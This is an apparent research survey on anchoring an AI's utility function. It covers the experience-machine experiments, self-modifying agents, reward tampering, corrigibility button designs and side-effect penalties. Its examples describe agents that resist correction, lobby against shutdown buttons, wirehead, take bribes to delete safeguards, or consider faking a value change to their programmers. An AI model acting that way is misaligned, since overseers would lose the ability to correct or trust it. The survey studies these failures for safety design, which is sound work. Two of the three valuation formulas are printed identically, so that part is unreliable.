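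Nozick's own explanation is that people want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine confines them to a reality made by other people, with no contact with anything deeper. Nozick then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would give its user any character she likes, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results she would have produced. He still objects that such machines live our lives for us. An agent whose U₀ counts only finished novels and living seedlings would not object to the result machine.

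In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick makes the point without a machine. A parent could wish for a child to have a happy life that rests on deceptions he will never detect: the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would call this a wonderful life. The son enjoys his success because he thinks it is real, but he wanted the success itself. In roughly the same way, the anchored greenhouse agent wants what its camera is meant to count, rather than a high count.

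### Starting inside the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking people whether they would leave the experience machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man tells you that your brain was plugged into the machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program, then offers to unplug you. De Brigard put this to three groups of 24 American undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, and told each group something different about life outside the machine.

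| Life outside the machine | Left the machine | Stayed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No description | 54% | 46% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

In a further version, which stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% stayed.

De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. Xiao, Lam and colleagues, who set out to replicate the classic findings, credit Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) with first demonstrating the bias in controlled experiments. Those experiments gave people the same hypothetical options in two versions, one that presented them all neutrally and one that labelled one of them the status quo. If this explanation is right, people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they start outside it. They may be defending the life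 they have, whether it is real or virtual.

The Monaco group is the best evidence that people are attached to the status quo. Moving to Monaco offers both reality and, presumably, more pleasure, yet half the students declined. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains that, so something else must have attached them to their present lives. But if attachment to the status quo were the whole explanation, nearly all the students who were given no description of their real lives should have stayed, and 54% of them chose to leave. The prison result mostly shows that people dislike prison. With 24 students in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with anything from about 30% to 70% in the wider population, so the gap between 54% and 50% could easily be chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13%, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was.

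### What people might be protecting

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's original scenario, which De Brigard had not done. Of 79 first-year students, 66 (84%) refused to plug in. According to the encyclopedia's account of the study, 34% of those who refused relied on something the scenario excludes, such as a worry that the machine might fail.

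Weijers then rewrote the scenario in stages. Removing irrelevant factors raised the share in favour of the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself added another 12. In the final version the stranger, Boris, has already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option preserves his status quo. This change added 12 more points, and about 55% said Boris should choose the machine. Only this last step isolates the effect of the status quo, and its size suggests that status quo bias accounts for a modest part of the refusals. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, however. Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

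Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that even this modest conclusion concedes too much to hedonism. De Brigard's version doesn't remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. In Weijers's version, nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences came from the machine, so a person could value reality, value pleasure more, and still recommend the machine. To separate these two values, Rowland told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three, or 90%, chose the real life. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant.

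Critics object that the design had no "it makes no difference" option. Rowland replies that participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A harder problem is that participants could choose the real life without giving up any pleasure, so even someone 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

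Another reply to De Brigard is that people do cling to what they have, but that this isn't irrational. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that leaving the machine means losing one's friends and home, and that a reasonable person wants to keep them. Weijers tested the claim about relationships in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He offered 140 online participants a permanent place in a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness, where they would meet enhanced versions of the people they loved but no real people, and 42% accepted. He told another 101 that their families and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% accepted.

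In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers takes this to show that reality matters less than people do, and that Nozick was wrong about its supreme importance. But the comparison also supports Nozick in one respect, because the machine supplied the experience of family and friends in both versions. Anyone who would refuse the first offer and accept the second therefore preferred a real family to a simulated one, which is a preference for contact with reality, directed at particular people. Some may instead have felt guilty about leaving their families, although the question included an instruction to ignore the effect on others. And 32% still preferred reality even when everyone they loved was gone from it.

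Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would. The survey's editors later wondered whether they should have asked if entering was rational. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) tested philosophers on several versions of the scenario. According to the encyclopedia, they were only slightly more consistent than other people, and 46% of those who chose reality misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople.

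De Brigard (2025) holds to his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He adds risk aversion as another explanation of the refusals and points to virtual environments such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life is full of other people, so it is a poor guide to a machine that contains none.

The experiments weaken Nozick's third premise but do not refute it. People refuse less often than he supposed, and part of their refusal has nothing to do with a preference for reality. This criticism applies less to his example of the deceived son, because nobody in it has to choose between staying and moving. But the example has the same weakness as Rowland's version, since the son gives up no happiness in the honest life.

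### Permission to care

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a more modest claim than Nozick's. He argues that it is legitimate to care about contact with reality for its own sake, and also legitimate not to. He describes a friend who would gladly enter an experience machine once the world's problems were solved. Carlsmith would miss him, but thinks the friend should have what he wants. But suppose a reader wants to know what happened in ancient Rome, and someone offers her a more entertaining false history with a button that makes her believe it. She can decline without a theory on which the true history is better for her.

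Carlsmith also complains that the usual scenarios leave out the most important details: whether the user is alone, how wrong she is about the simulated world and the real one, and whether she knows where she is. A shared simulation whose inhabitants understand their situation has little in common with solitary delusion. His own examples are therefore of people who are badly wrong even by the simulation's standards, which avoids the dispute over whether virtual objects are real. A physicist works passionately on the laws of her simulated world, but the machine feeds her data that those laws would never produce and makes her overlook her errors. An activist wins victories that change nothing, for a cause that would have been disastrous. A husband looks into the eyes of a crude figure that vanishes when he turns away.

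He then sets up the choice as De Brigard does, with the reader already in the machine, so that any status quo bias favours staying. Life outside is somewhat less pleasant and offers little chance to do good, but it has real people and real discoveries to make. A hedonist thinking only of her own good would stay, because leaving means less pleasure. Carlsmith would usually leave, but he admits he would hesitate if the real world would make him listless and depressed, because he also cares how vivid and engaged his experience is.

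Carlsmith's examples are, as he says, deliberately one-sided, and the physicist's case combines two harms. The machine damages her reasoning, so a reader may want her rescued even if it taught her nothing false about the world. Carlsmith also doubts whether "contact" means more than accurate belief. Accurate belief may be enough for the physicist, but a marriage seems to need something more, and he has no account of what that is. These doubts do little to weaken his main claim, since people can care about something they can't fully define.

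### Writing a utility function for other people

Suppose U₀ measures how happy the people of a town are, by today's definition of happiness. Although this function is anchored, an agent that maximises it may still put the whole town into experience machines, because they would be actual people and actually happy. Anchoring gives the agent a reason to keep track of the world but no reason to let anyone else do so. If the townspeople value real friends over apparent ones, U₀ has to reflect that preference.

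Suppose 100 people split as Weijers's participants did in 2018, with 42 who would enter the machine and 58 who would not. The other numbers in this example are invented. Everyone values life in the machine at 9 and the experiences of ordinary life at 6, but the 58 also value contact with reality at 5, so ordinary life is worth 11 to them. The example assumes that these values can be added across people.

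| Policy | Value counting experience only | Value by people's own standards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone in machines | **900** | 900 |
| Everyone outside | 600 | 890 |
| Each person chooses | 726 | **1,016** |

An agent that counts only experience forces the 58 into machines, although they will never complain. An agent that insists on reality for everyone does slightly worse here, because it overrides the 42. Carlsmith's view favours the third policy, but Nozick holds that "connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it". On that view, a designer should give contact some weight even in the lives of people who don't want it.

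U₀ could score how far people get what they want, without listing contact with reality as a separate good. People who want real friends would then count as worse off with simulated ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes getting what one wants from believing that one has got it, and U₀ would have to measure the first, because the experience machine supplies the belief perfectly. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the thought experiment poses no problem for theories based on desire. One difficulty is that such a theory gives a person who wants to enter the machine no reason to stay out. Whether this counts against the theory depends on whether one agrees with Nozick or with Carlsmith.

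A preference for doing things oneself is just as easy to leave out. A gardener may want to raise her seedlings with her own hands. An agent that raises all 100 for her acts as a result machine, giving her the result without her doing the work. A complete world history includes who did the watering, so U₀ can depend on it, but only if the designer thought to include that preference.

It is harder to say how much weight these preferences should get. Acceptance of the machine ran from 16% to 68% across Weijers's versions, and De Brigard's students were asked to imagine learning that they were already inside. An agent that moved people into machines before asking them could get consent from many who would have refused beforehand. A designer who doesn't know the weight can still reason as Rowland's critics do and tell the agent to prefer the real good whenever the experiences are equal. But that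 rule only breaks ties, and a substitute is usually tempting because it is cheaper or more pleasant than the real thing. In those cases the agent needs to know how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

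## Judging future outcomes by the present utility function

Even a utility function that carefully balances pleasure against contact with reality gives no protection if the agent can later replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. An anchor therefore has to fix the utility function as well as the world it applies to. In the greenhouse example, Plan D redefines "plant" to include pots, so it is worth 100 by the agent's future definition but only 10 by its present one.

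Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s that could change its own heuristics and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of arriving in the morning to find it "dead". Overnight it had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, so it could meet its goal by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by moving the judging code to where Eurisko couldn't edit it. The theoretical work is more ambitious, seeking an agent that can change its own utility function but doesn't want to.

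### Three ways of valuing a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues model an agent that can replace its utility function with any other. Each of its actions has two parts, something it does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will hold next. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

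Whether it submits the command depends on how it values the future. Let t be the present step, hₖ the history up to a later step k, and uₖ the utility function in force at step k. With γ again as the discount factor, three kinds of agent maximise the expected value of

Hedonistic: Σ γ^(k−t) × uₖ₊₁(hₖ)

Ignorant: Σ γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ)

Realistic: Σ γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ)

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have after that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step by their current utility function. The ignorant agent assumes its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) will make every later choice, while the realistic agent expects each later choice to come from whatever policy its self-modifications have put in place by then.

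A greenhouse with two seasons separates the three. Each season brings 100 new seedlings in 100 pots, and tending saves 80 of them. During the first season the agent can also rewrite its definition, which takes no time. After the rewrite every outcome scores 100, because there are 100 pots whatever it does, so assume that it neglects the second season's seedlings and only 10 live. Ignoring the discount, the agents compare these totals:

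| Agent | Keeps its definition | Rewrites it | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 160 | 200 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 160 | 160 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 160 | 90 | Keeps |

Only the realistic agent's figures match the number of seedlings that would live.

### What the theorems establish

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for each agent. A hedonistic agent that permanently sets its utility to 1 gets the highest possible score at every step, so no other policy can do better. Afterwards, it might not care whether anyone switches it off, or it might care only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

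An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It therefore has no motive either to damage itself or to avoid damage, and an arbitrary choice between equally valued policies could ruin it. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent.

The realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that are harmless as judged by its original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent is about to install a successor that would, after some possible observation, choose worse than the present policy. The agent assigns every possible observation a probability above zero, so the bad choice lowers the expected score. Keeping the present policy would avoid this loss without losing anything else. Installing the successor is therefore not the best action,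 which contradicts the assumption that the agent takes the best action. The same argument applies to each later step. The agent can still adopt faster code that behaves the same way, and the designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

Hibbard had already proved that his agent would not modify itself, but he assumed that it would change only for a strict improvement, since it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop that assumption. They point out that Hibbard's result shows that some optimal policy does not modify the agent, which is true even for ignorant agents. Their own result is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

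However, the theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may act badly in others. It assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and how, and that what the agent observes never depends on its modifications, so nobody else can react to them. The theorem also concerns only the utility function. A realistic chess agent won't set its utility to 1, but it could still alter the chess program to report victories. This is the same fault as in the greenhouse recording, and it needs a separate remedy, a utility function about the world.

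### Current-reward-function optimisation

The same idea exists for agents that learn from rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, while designing the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. His solution was to have the machine score simulated futures with its current reward function. If Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Θₜ the setting of the reward function at that step and k the present step, the agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

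*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as an elegant solution that is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function. Many reinforcement learners receive rewards without knowing the function that produces them, so they can only score an imagined future using a guess at that function.

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) contrasts agents that evaluate plans by the output of a box with agents that evaluate plans by their own utility function. The first kind predicts what the box will display after a rewrite, while the second applies its current utility function to the future it predicts. Both can contain the same code for counting plants, but the first kind treats that code as something to influence, while the second uses it to choose between plans.

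Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse the method with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may have no reason to influence it.

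An ordinary reinforcement learner's action today can change tomorrow's reward function, and so tomorrow's reward. Scoring outcomes by today's function removes the effect on reward, but a changed function can still change tomorrow's action. That action affects the state of the world the day after, which is scored by today's function. An agent that plans around changes to its reward function therefore has a reason to keep the function as it is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this agent, which is the same as the realistic agent, TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency. A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it would also choose all later ones by today's function. It therefore ignores how a changed function would affect its later actions, and has no reason either to protect the function or to change it.

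They compare the agents on a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also reverse the reward for rocks or for diamonds by standing on one of two other squares.

| Agent | Treatment of the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
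| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Makes both rewards positive | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and both squares | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Leaves the squares alone, doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent resembles the ignorant agent, whose indifference looked like a defect in the greenhouse example. Here, that indifference lets a trustworthy user repair a mistake. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A TI-ignoring agent can also waste effort, such as by carrying rocks to the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

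It isn't fully anchored, either. At every step it uses its current utility function, so it never gains by rewriting that function, but the function can drift far from U₀ if other people change it or it gets damaged. A TI-considering agent keeps U₀ if three assumptions hold. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world will develop. And the rewards it assigns must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has.

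### Do capable agents keep their goals?

In a passage that Hibbard quotes, Schmidhuber concluded that a Gödel machine would rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful "according to the present utility function". Steve Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it.

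This argument needs premises that many machines don't satisfy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three: the agent predicts outcomes and evaluates them by its current utility function, it foresees how a modification would change its later behaviour, and its utility function doesn't itself reward modification. Model-free learners don't meet the first, because they learn which actions bring reward without modelling the world. Q-learning, a common method that rates each action as though the best possible choices will follow it, doesn't meet the second. A learned reward function may not meet the third. Eurisko is a weak counterexample to Omohundro because nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it met the first premise by predicting the results of its edit and evaluating them by its old rules.

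In 2013 Yampolskiy wrote that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for capable self-improving machines, though he added that many people thought such machines would choose not to wirehead. Several of the remedies he examines try to stop an agent that wants to tamper with its reward function. A designer can hide the function, but a superintelligent system might break the protection, get access through a third party or put pressure on the designer. If the function resets itself after each edit, the agent could make a series of temporary edits. These criticisms are convincing, but a realistic agent doesn't want to tamper with its reward function.

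Yampolskiy also observes that people strongly prefer changing the world to fit their values over changing their values to fit the world, and that this preference could be modified. But an agent that judges by its present utility function would also use that function to judge the modification, and would normally reject it. Part of the disagreement is over what "wireheading" means. His list of dangers includes false sensory input and manipulation of the people the machine serves, and the theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out either.

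His argument is stronger if the question is what people will build. The theorem describes an agent that uses the realistic value function, but it gives no way to tell whether a trained machine is such an agent. Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may often avoid wireheading because they are either too dumb to find out how or smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. He calls the argument speculative and says that experiments could prove it wrong. The argument also leaves open a worrying case in between, where a machine is clever enough to find the exploit but not built to evaluate it by its present goals.

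### Giving up a goal in order to serve it

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, accept that a rational agent judges every change by its current utility function, and argue that this will sometimes lead it to change that function. For this to happen, the agent must expect the change to produce better outcomes by its current function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

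The first condition can be met because other agents may respond to the utility function itself. If they didn't, the agent could adopt any new behaviour that scores better by the old function and keep the function. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the agent values unless it comes to value something else. In a milder case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would visibly suffer enormously from receiving less than $80, it will probably get $80. But if both agents have made themselves like this, neither gets anything.

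Promises work in a similar way. An agent promises Alice a reward for cooperating, but once she has cooperated, it gains nothing by paying. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the agent could visibly give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word, she would cooperate, and both would be better off.

Omohundro had allowed for such cases. In the passage that Miller and colleagues quote, he says that an agent might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function, even if taking revenge would harm the agent itself. He also made exceptions for agents that care about the form of their utility function and agents that need a lot of resources to store it. The examples don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications. An agent whose opponents can read its utility function also violates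 the requirement that the function be private. But the examples show that this requirement could easily fail, since an agent's actions may reveal its values even if it hides its code.

A sequence of such changes can defeat the original goal. In one of their stories, an agent that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both change their utility functions to value the two equally so that they can trust each other. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new functions, the extra thumbtacks that three allies could make outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although each change was an improvement according to the function it held at the time.

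The agent could have protected itself by making its first new function rule out any later change that would be a loss under the original function, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it. An agent with an anchored utility function faces the same problem, because U₀ governs its choices only while the agent still has it. If the agent replaces U₀ because doing so scores higher under U₀, everything afterwards depends on how well it predicted what the replacement would do.

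Simple games and stories give little indication of how often this would happen. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than everything around it would have little reason to change its utility function, while agents in fierce competition might all end up with nearly the same one. For an agent under human control, the observers who matter most are its programmers. In Miller and colleagues' opening story, a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off changes its utility function to give their wishes equal weight, because it will then make more paperclips. It first considers faking the change, and rejects this only because it would probably get caught.

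### The cost of a fixed standard

A realistic agent resists correction for the same reason it refuses plan D. Suppose today's definition mistakenly counts weeds as plants. Left alone, the agent fills the greenhouse with 100 weeds and scores 100. If the designer corrects the definition, the agent will pull up the weeds and raise 80 seedlings, which today's definition scores at 80. The agent would therefore give up as many as 19 points to prevent the correction. Repairing the definition and corrupting it both lower the agent's score, and the agent has only today's definition with which to distinguish them.

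Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this and also raise a problem with exploration. Designers often make a learning agent occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. It may also stop itself from learning new values.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designs an agent that accepts correction and still protects its utility function. In his example, the agent runs a car factory that can build 10 cars at each step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Unless the agent interferes, people will press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can also give up one car at any step to lobby for an earlier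 or later press.

In Holtman's simulations, an agent with no safeguard lobbies to delay the button press whenever it has any influence. With enough influence, it keeps the button unpressed for the whole 25-step life of the factory. Raising the later reward for electric cars can remove the motive to lobby, but only if the reward is set exactly right. At one level of lobbying power, a reward of 2 ended the lobbying, while a reward of 2.5 made the agent lobby for the button to be pressed earlier.

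His solution builds on an insight of Stuart Armstrong's, that the agent can calculate the balance itself at the moment of the press. It then receives a one-off bonus of

V(normal) − V(stopped)

where V(normal) is the value it could have expected if the old rewards had continued, and V(stopped) is the value it now expects under the new ones. With ten steps left and no discount, these are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 for petrol cars and 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 for electric ones. The bonus is 100, and adding the 100 that the electric cars will earn brings the total to 200, exactly what the agent would have had without the press. The timing of the press therefore makes no difference to its score. At each of the five levels of influence that Holtman compares, the agent stops lobbying, and it switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button.

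The agent still judges the future by its current reward function and has a reason to preserve it. But that function includes the button, the stop behaviour and the bonus. When people press the button, the function stays the same and a different part of it applies. The TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to every change in its reward function, including damage, whereas Holtman's is indifferent only to the one change its designers have authorised.

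In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out the standard requirements for such an agent and found that the designs they examined gave it no reason to make its successors obey the button. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent never needs to protect it. He proves that his own design behaves as intended if the agent can preserve its utility function and the rest of the world doesn't react to which function it holds. He also assumes that the agent's sensors count correctly.

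His simulations show what can go wrong without those conditions. In one, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars to delete the bonus. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, then lobbies against the button like the original agent. Miller and colleagues describe this kind of bargain. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars, but it could also lead the agent to build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, or to pay anyone who makes a barely credible threat to tamper with the function.

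Because the agent is indifferent to the button press, it invests as though nobody will ever press the button, and may improve its petrol car line one step before it has to abandon it. It also won't give up a single car to save the equipment it will need for making electric ones, unless it faces a separate penalty for losing that equipment, which Holtman adds. The agent will press or disable the button itself if doing so raises production by even 1%, so he recommends making such interference take a lot of resources. For example, the agent could need a regular signed message from its operators to keep its normal rewards, and they could stop it by not sending the message.

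Holtman reports that he later found a case in which an agent meets all the stated requirements but is still less open to correction than people would want. The design also requires someone to write the stop behaviour in advance. If the designers discover after the button is pressed that they want a kind of car that neither part of the function describes, they have to dismantle the agent and start another.

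## Measuring outcomes from a fixed baseline state

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone, so a designer might instead fix a baseline state of the world and have the agent measure outcomes from it. This is the most literal way to anchor a utility function, but in its simplest form it doesn't change what the agent does.

### Subtracting the starting value

Let V(s) be the value of the state s in which a plan ends, and s₀ the state in which the agent started. If the agent maximises V(s) − V(s₀), the expected score of a plan p is

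Σ P(s | p) × (V(s) − V(s₀)) = Σ P(s | p) × V(s) − V(s₀)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the same for every plan, so the plans keep their order. With 100 living seedlings at the start, tending them scores 80 − 100 = −20 and playing the recording scores 10 − 100 = −90. The gap is 70, as it was without the subtraction. The agent doesn't even need to know s₀. It may be unsure how many seedlings were alive at the start, but no plan can alter that number, so it subtracts the same estimate every time.

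Subtracting the baseline does affect the agent's choices if the agent subtracts it at every step and can choose when to stop. An agent that scores −20 a season would score highest by closing the greenhouse at once. Otherwise, a baseline changes choices only if it moves, if losses relative to it count for more than gains, or if departing from it carries a penalty.

### Baselines that move

Suppose the benches start empty and the agent works for five seasons. It can raise 80 plants in the first season and keep them, or it can clear them away in the second and fourth seasons and grow new ones in the third and fifth.

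| What the agent earns each season | Keeps its plants | Clears and regrows them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any increase over last season | 80 | **240** |
| The change since last season, losses included | 80 | 80 |
| The count minus the count at the start | **400** | 240 |

Under the first rule, the agent gains another 80 utility each time it destroys 80 plants and regrows them, because clearing the benches drops the baseline to zero. If losses count too, the cycle adds nothing. If outcomes are measured from a fixed s₀, the cycle lowers the agent's utility by 160.

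Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over the agent's whole life, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + ... = −Φ(s₀)

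since every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. The additions therefore amount to subtracting a constant, and no choice changes.

In a lecture also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the theorem with a bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each round trip, and never reach the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a step back loses the bonus of 3 that the step forward gained, so going back and forth no longer produces a net gain. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling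 away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, may make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment. More changes may be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set for each task. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the original theorem in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. So a baseline can move without doing harm if the agent later loses whatever reward it gained from the movement.

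### When losses count for more

People often judge outcomes from a reference point. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people care more about gains and losses from that point than about their total wealth, and they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

The baseline can change a choice even when V is just the number of plants. Suppose the gardener can have 80 plants for certain or an equal chance of 90 and 70, and she counts each plant below the baseline double. With a baseline of 80 plants, the certain option is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she refuses the gamble. With a baseline of 60, neither option can produce a loss and both are worth 20 on average, so she is indifferent.

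The source of the reference point therefore matters. *Reference dependence*, a chapter on behavioural economics, lists the status quo, past consumption, goals and recent expectations as candidates. An artificial agent that measured results against its own expectations could turn losses into gains by learning to expect less, which is a subtler version of rewriting the definition of a plant. Fixing the reference point at s₀ prevents this, although the agent would still be more cautious near s₀ than far above it.

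### Penalties for departing from the baseline

A stronger use of a baseline is to charge the agent for moving the world away from it. The agent then maximises

V(s) − μ × d(s, b)

where b is the baseline, d measures how far s is from b, and μ sets the price of departure. (Some training methods penalise departures from a reference policy, a way of choosing actions, instead of a reference state.) Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the purpose with a vase and an omelette. An agent hurrying across a room should go around a vase even though nobody mentioned vases, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette. A well-chosen price deters the agent from breaking the vase to save a few steps, but not from breaking the eggs.

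The obvious baseline is the starting state, but this penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. A greenhouse agent with this baseline might lock the door to stop customers from collecting their plants.

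Another choice for b is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its good work. In a second grid, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

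The stepwise baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. But in its plain form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not save it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two futures that would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline.

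### Measuring the distance

A simple measure of distance is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states x:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here N is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. Three vases, each whole or broken, give eight states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 7/8.

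Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and distance, using a simple learning agent and averaging over 20 runs. A third grid contained a box that the agent had to push aside, and taking the shortest route would jam the box permanently in a corner. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts how long it takes to reach each state.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
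|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Usually leaves the dish | Keeps the vase off the belt | Jams the box |
| Starting state | Takes the dish | Keeps the vase off the belt | Spares the corner |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back | Spares the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase off the belt | Spares the corner |

Only the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. The simpler measure, whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline because the safe and unsafe pushes were both irreversible and therefore received the same penalty.

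The agent with no penalty did almost perfectly on the vase grid (0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1) and fairly well on the sushi grid (0.8). Those two grids therefore mainly show the harm a badly chosen penalty can do, and only the box grid shows a penalty preventing damage. Krakovna and colleagues also chose a separate weight on departures from the baseline for each penalty and grid, using a measure of the designer's true preferences that the agent never saw. A designer who had such a measure for the real world would hardly need the penalty. The researchers present the grids as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical in more complex environments.

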